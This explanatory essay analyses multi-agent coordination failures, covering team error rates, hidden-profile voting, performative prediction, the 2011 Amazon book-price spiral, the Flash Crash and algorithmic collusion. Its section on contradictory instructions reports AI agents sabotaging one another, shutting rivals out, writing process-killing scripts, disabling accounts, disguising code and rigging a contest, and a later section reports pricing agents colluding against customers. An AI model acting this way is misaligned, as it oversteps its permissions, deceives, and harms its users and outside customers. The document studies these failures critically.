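Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that teams made 17 or four times as many mistakes. Overall, a single agent failed on 53% of tasks, centralised teams on 54%, and independent agents on 63%, which is 1.2 times the single agent's rate. The amplification figure also did not predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

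The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the program that combined their answers did not compare them or take a vote. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence of how independent agents would perform if someone checked their answers.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a set of tasks. When one agent already does well, a team has less room to improve on it but still uses resources on discussion. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, though. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent in office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse in command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34% of the time.

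The fixed budget also matters because a company that uses more agents usually pays for more computing too. In the main experiment by Du and colleagues, teams of eight agents fully met 16.0% of the groups of requirements in long software projects, while one agent met 8.2%. The teams used 13 times as many tokens overall, and far more for each success.

### When one agent holds the deciding fact

A group can also fail because its members do not pass on what they know. Suppose four agents choose between two houses. All four know the same three advantages of the first house, and each knows one different advantage of the second. Each agent counts three advantages against one and prefers the first house. Together, they know four advantages of the second house and only three of the first. A vote without discussion would be unanimous and wrong, because the shared facts lead all four agents to the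 same error. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which held a discussion and then voted, with 400 runs for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time, so the coordination gap was about 15 points for Mythos 5 and more than 60 for the others. Human groups have the same weakness, as their discussions tend to return to what everyone already knows.

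More trust would not fully solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent therefore has to judge when to take a lone dissenter seriously and when to doubt it.

### Three agents with contradictory instructions

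In the cases so far, the agents had the same goal. Anthropic also examined what happens when people unknowingly give agents incompatible instructions. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Each run had a four-hour limit, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models soon treated the others' obstruction as deliberate. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, with increasing aggression. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, often after the agents had identified the conflict in their instructions, apologised, removed their harmful changes and asked a person to decide. Some conflicts continued until time ran out.

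Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of these truces came only after one agent had shut the others out and then reversed that. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to keep. One agent looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but favoured its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, so peace among the agents did not necessarily give those users what they wanted.

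The agents' goals conflicted because the program could end up in only one language, so this was not miscoordination in the strict sense. But each agent misread the others as hostile when they too were following instructions. Better communication could stop the sabotage, but only the people who gave the conflicting instructions had the authority to choose between them.

### Whether greater capability prevents miscoordination

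Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, because capable agents that share a goal can announce a plan and follow it. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence".

Several results support the first view. Mythos 5 handled hidden profiles, lying scouts and contradictory instructions far better than earlier models did, and GPT-5.5 had a much smaller coordination gap than GPT-5. *CoCoBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in planning tasks for agents acting in a physical setting. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained comparatively stable as teams grew. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four. Removing the images did not lower the scores, so the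 agents' main difficulty was planning together rather than seeing.

Other results show that skill at a task does not always bring skill at sharing it. Two Opus 4.6 agents working together completed half as many CooperBench tasks as one agent working alone. In Anthropic's flaw search, Mythos Preview found 266 flaws and Opus 4.8 found 41, yet in the game project both models mostly avoided working on the same files. In the conflict over programming languages, the Mythos models often shut others out before making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner.

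*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates the ability to cooperate from the willingness to do so. Agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and senders lost nothing by sharing information, but several widely used models still withheld it. These models understood the task and performed almost perfectly once the researchers automated the sharing, so lack of skill was not the main problem. A small bonus for the sender improved their cooperation. Models that failed through lack of skill needed step-by-step procedures.

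The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hammond and colleagues describe what agents with a common goal should become able to do, while Anthropic describes what agents do without being trained or organised to coordinate. The results fit a middle position, in which newer models usually coordinate better but a model's other abilities do not reliably predict how well it coordinates. None of these experiments varied capability while keeping training the same, so if developers have trained recent models to work in groups, that training could explain some of the improvement.

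More capable agents also do better alone, so a stronger pair may fail less often than a weaker one and still do worse than a single copy of the same model. The coordination gap is therefore more useful than the pair's score for deciding whether to use a pair.

### When to divide the work

It is often better for agents to keep to separate files than to coordinate. Their work is then only weakly coupled, so each can treat the others as fixed with little harm. To see how much time this can save, suppose a job takes one agent 12 hours, n agents split it evenly, and each spends half an hour coordinating with every other agent. The job then takes 12/n + 0.5(n − 1) hours. Five agents finish fastest, in 4.4 hours, while eight take 5 hours. If dividing the work more cleanly cuts the half hour to three minutes, the fastest team has 15 or 16 agents and finishes in 1.5 hours.

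A task has to be divided among agents where its parts are already separate. Agents can search different projects for flaws because missing a flaw in one does not affect the search of another. They can also divide financial research if someone combines the results at the end. But when two features change the same function, one agent should usually write both. Splitting them between two agents only postpones the conflict until the merge, when neither agent knows enough about the other's feature to resolve it.

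Many projects fall between these cases, with parts that are mostly separate but meet at a few shared points. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes treating such projects as a scheduling problem. Before the agents start, a planner takes a list of what each job will change and schedules the jobs so that agents working at the same time never change the same code. It also orders the merges so that a change to a shared interface is merged before the code that relies on it. Warnings during the work can come too late, because agents may finish an edit within seconds.

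Giving each agent a list of files to edit works only if the lists are accurate and the agents keep to them. An agent may discover halfway through that its feature requires a change to another agent's file. If it stays within its own files, it may copy the code it needs or work around the problem, which can leave the program with two versions of the same function. To avoid this, the agents need a way to revise the division, such as a coordinator that can reassign the file.

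## Deployed algorithms that change the environment they were built for

Programs owned by different companies usually have no coordinator and can react to each other without either owner knowing. Suppose one seller's program sets its price at *a* times a rival's last price, and the rival's program then sets its price at *b* times that. Every full round multiplies both prices by *ab*. The loop is stable only if *ab* is at most 1; otherwise, prices grow without limit.

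In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon created a feedback loop by using programs that each set a price as a multiple of the other's. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes finding two new copies of an out-of-print textbook on sale for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the second program raised its own price to 1.270589 times the first. The product of the two multiples is 1.268, so prices rose by 27% a day. Ten rounds after Eisen first saw the listings, the more expensive copy cost $23,698,655.93. The next day the lower price dropped to $106.23, and the higher one then fell to $134.97. Under the same rules, prices would have returned to their peak in 51 days.

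Each rule makes sense under the strategic assumption that the other price is fixed. The cheaper seller wanted to price slightly below its competitor. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered it. In a test against a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped. A simple price limit would have prevented the spiral without either owner needing to know the other's rule. If the cheaper seller's program had never gone above $60, the other would have stopped at $76.24.

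### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can form a similar loop with the people it describes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Ordinary machine learning relies on the environmental assumption here, because it fits a model to data from a source that the model does not affect. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ). A company that keeps retraining on its latest data follows the rule

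θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

Their biased-coin example can be adapted to the bank. Suppose that 60% of one group of applicants and 40% of another would default if the bank treated them alike. The model predicts rates of 50% + θ and 50% − θ, and the interest the bank charges based on those predictions moves the true rates to 50% ± (10% + 0.3θ). The bank first fits θ = 10 points. In the next round of data, the rates are 13 points from 50%, and in the round after that, 13.9. Retraining converges on 14.3 points, where the model predicts exactly the default rates it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

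Their condition for convergence uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity s is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure the shift by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness b limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The curvature k is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

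Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most sb/k, so retraining converges whenever sb/k is below 1. In the bank example, the factor is 0.3. As with the booksellers, the outcome depends on whether each pass around the loop shrinks or enlarges a disturbance.

Without such a condition, a stable model may not exist. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the app predicts a jam with probability 1, drivers stay away, so the retrained model predicts 0 and they crowd back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any sb/k of 1 or more, retraining fails in some cases, though not in all.

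A stable model can have a higher loss than another model. The bank's average squared error is 0.230 at the stable point, but it would fall to 0.225 at θ = 25 points. The model would then predict that 75% of the riskier group will default, and 67.5% would. This prediction estimates the default rate less accurately, but it moves the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal. It is optimal only in that it minimizes the bank's prediction error, and it causes more defaults in the riskier group than the stable model does.

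Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Ls/k of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can still be far from optimal. The results are compatible because the bound is small only if people respond weakly (small s) or the loss curves sharply (large k). If the bank's predictions moved default rates by 0.39θ instead of 0.3θ, the stable θ would be 16 points and the optimal one 45.

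### Several forecasters on one road

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the framework to companies whose data depend on one another's models. At a stable equilibrium, no company would change its model after retraining on the data that all the models together produce. At a Nash equilibrium, each company also allows for the effect of its own model on its data, while holding the other models fixed. Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

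√[Σ(sᵢbᵢ/k)²] < 1,

where the sum runs over the companies and sᵢ measures how strongly company i's data respond to everyone's models.

Navigation apps are one example. Suppose the delay on a road, in minutes, is 60 minus 0.3 times each app's forecast, because an app's users avoid the road when it forecasts a long delay. With n apps, the condition for stability is that 0.3n is less than 1. Three apps that each adopt the latest delay as their next forecast will settle at 31.6 minutes, but a fourth makes the system unstable. If all four forecast 30 minutes, the delay is 24, then 31.2, 22.6 and 32.9, and the swings keep growing until drivers run out of alternative routes. Any of the four would pass a test on its own, since a single app's errors shrink by 70% with each retraining. The example assumes that every app brings its own users. If the apps divided a fixed group of drivers among them,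 adding another would not increase their combined influence.

With more cautious updates, the problem appears only when there are more apps. If each app moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest delay, the forecasts settle with up to nine apps but not with ten or more. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a similar result for forecasters that predict the same outcome and push it away from their predictions, such as hedge funds whose trades move prices. With small enough learning rates, the forecasters converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. But at any fixed learning rate, enough combined influence on the outcome produces chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different forecasts later.

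A weaker kind of stability requires less caution. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), if every company uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of all the models they have deployed is approximately stable. As in matching pennies, this stability applies to the whole history of play, and the models in use on the last day may still be oscillating.

### The Flash Crash

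On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). Staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings that September. The main indices, already down more than 4% that day, dropped a further 5–6%, according to the summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15%.

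The regulators' account, from the extracts in Mother Jones (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, gives different parts to different traders:

- A large investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, added to the selling. When they found too few other buyers, they began passing contracts rapidly among themselves.
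- Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the combined selling drove the futures down by about 3%, and a fund that tracks the same index fell by the same amount. In the roughly 15 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

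This trading could have sped up the original program, which responded to volume. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to m trades in the next minute, as fast traders pass it on. The program would then sell another 0.09m contracts in response. If m is 5, its sales build up to 1.8 times what they would have been without these extra trades. If m exceeds 11, they keep growing until the order is complete. The program's designer presumably meant the 9% rule to keep its sales small compared with the market, but volume is a poor measure of demand when the same contracts keep changing hands. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold all 75,000 contracts in no more than 20 minutes.

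It is uncertain how much of the crash was due to interaction. The order caused the largest change in any trader's E-Mini position that year, and a sale of that size with no regard to price would probably have lowered prices in any falling market. The responses of other programs better explain why the fall was so fast and spread to thousands of shares. However, nobody can rerun the afternoon without the order or without the fast traders, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the official explanation unconvincing.

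Language-model agents can set up loops of this kind themselves. Anthropic based its experiment with contradictory programming instructions on behaviour it had observed in deployment, though it does not describe the original case. In the experiment, agents wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for a rival's processes and shut them down. Once running, such a script continues the conflict without further decisions by the agent that wrote it. The agents also disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's.

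### Can AI built for a fixed world cooperate?

Trivedi and colleagues draw a general conclusion from cases like these: a highly capable AI that its developers built for an unresponsive world is unlikely to be cooperative. By cooperation they mean the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which may include competition. They identify three assumptions in current AI development:

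- Exogeneity: the system's policy does not affect the process that generates its data.
- Stationarity: conditions after deployment match those in training and testing.
- Singleton framing: other agents are part of the environment, and the system only has to predict them.

Exogeneity is the environmental assumption, and singleton framing is a form of the strategic assumption. Stationarity can fail because exogeneity or singleton framing fails, or for outside reasons such as the change of seasons. Trivedi and colleagues use "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes that the deployed system causes through other agents' responses to it. The resulting train-test-deploy gap is the system's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have responded.

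Their main formal claim is that when a system is optimised against historical data, the change that most improves its score in training can lower its score after deployment. In one of their imagined cases, booking systems reserve tables nobody will use, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Suppose each extra false booking raises a user's chance of getting a table by 4 percentage points if restaurants do not react, and each overbooked table lowers it by 2. The user still gains 2 points if restaurants overbook by one table for every false booking, but loses 2 points if they overbook by three. Historical data would show a gain of 4 points in both cases.

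Trivedi and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. The effect of a policy change after deployment is its direct effect plus the effect of everyone's adaptation to it. If the adaptation is harmful and large enough, the total is negative. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the conditions. Their formula for the harm is also incomplete, because it requires that more overbooking would hurt the user but not that restaurants respond by overbooking more. If false bookings led restaurants to overbook less, a stronger response would help the user.

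The proof also does not show that more capable systems undermine themselves more. It measures how aggressively a system exploits a pattern by how strongly others respond, but the two can vary separately. For example, restaurants might overbook by one table per false booking whether a system makes ten false bookings or a thousand.

The real examples show that people and institutions respond to deployed systems, which is a weaker claim. Trivedi and colleagues cite research suggesting that habitual users of satellite navigation form poorer mental maps, and that writers tend to use the phrases that predictive text suggests. They present these cases as signs that systems undermine themselves, but a driver with a poor mental map needs the navigation system more, and a writer who accepts suggestions becomes easier to predict. These changes may be bad for people, yet they make the environment suit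 the system better, as the bank's predictions did. Electricity grids are a clearer example of self-undermining. Devices that respond to the same price signal can all switch on together, cause a price spike and then switch off.

Self-undermining also differs from a failure to cooperate, because the proof concerns the deployed system's own score and cooperation concerns the outcome for everyone. If restaurants found a defence that made false bookings useless, the booking system would have undermined itself, but other diners would be better off.

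Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability would not necessarily let a system predict how others will respond, because no historical data can show the effects of a deployment that has never happened, and other agents may react to the prediction itself. A system that models agents who are modelling it must also stop the regress somewhere, which means treating something as fixed again. They also argue that even a correct prediction would not entitle a system to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it. This is a political claim about legitimacy, so better forecasting could not refute it.

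Their reply about prediction is persuasive for large, unprecedented deployments but too broad as a general rule. The bank's retraining reaches a stable point without a model of how applicants respond, because they respond only weakly. Narang and colleagues also give methods for companies to estimate their own effects on the data and use the estimates to find a Nash equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if scale were enough to solve coordination failures, these failures would diminish as capability grew, and that they have not. Anthropic's experiments with older and newer models gave mixed results on this point.

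Trivedi and colleagues propose testing systems against counterparts that adapt to them. The test's designers would have to choose how the counterparts learn, how many levels of mutual prediction to include and which equilibrium to measure. They would also need scores that remain comparable when the counterparts change. Trivedi and colleagues say no existing approach meets all these requirements.

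### When adaptation harms outsiders

Agents that adapt to one another can also coordinate at other people's expense. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest, splitting equally if prices are tied. If all four charge 12, each earns 50. A seller that treats the other prices as fixed would cut its price to 11.99 and expect to earn 199. If every seller reasons like this, the price falls almost to 10. But if each seller expects the others to match any cut at once, it expects to earn only 49.75 from cutting, so it keeps its price at 12. Each seller then still earns 50, and the customers together pay almost 200 more than they would if the sellers treated each other's prices as fixed.

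Anthropic ran a pricing game of this type with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone does not prove it, because sellers who had competed the price down to 10.01 would also have matching prices. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far the final prices were above cost.

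Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and later work that found the same with language models. They treat these results as further examples of systems that fail among other adaptive agents, but the algorithms succeeded for the sellers. Training the algorithms to anticipate one another more accurately could make the high prices easier to sustain, so protecting customers would require a different remedy from stopping a price spiral.
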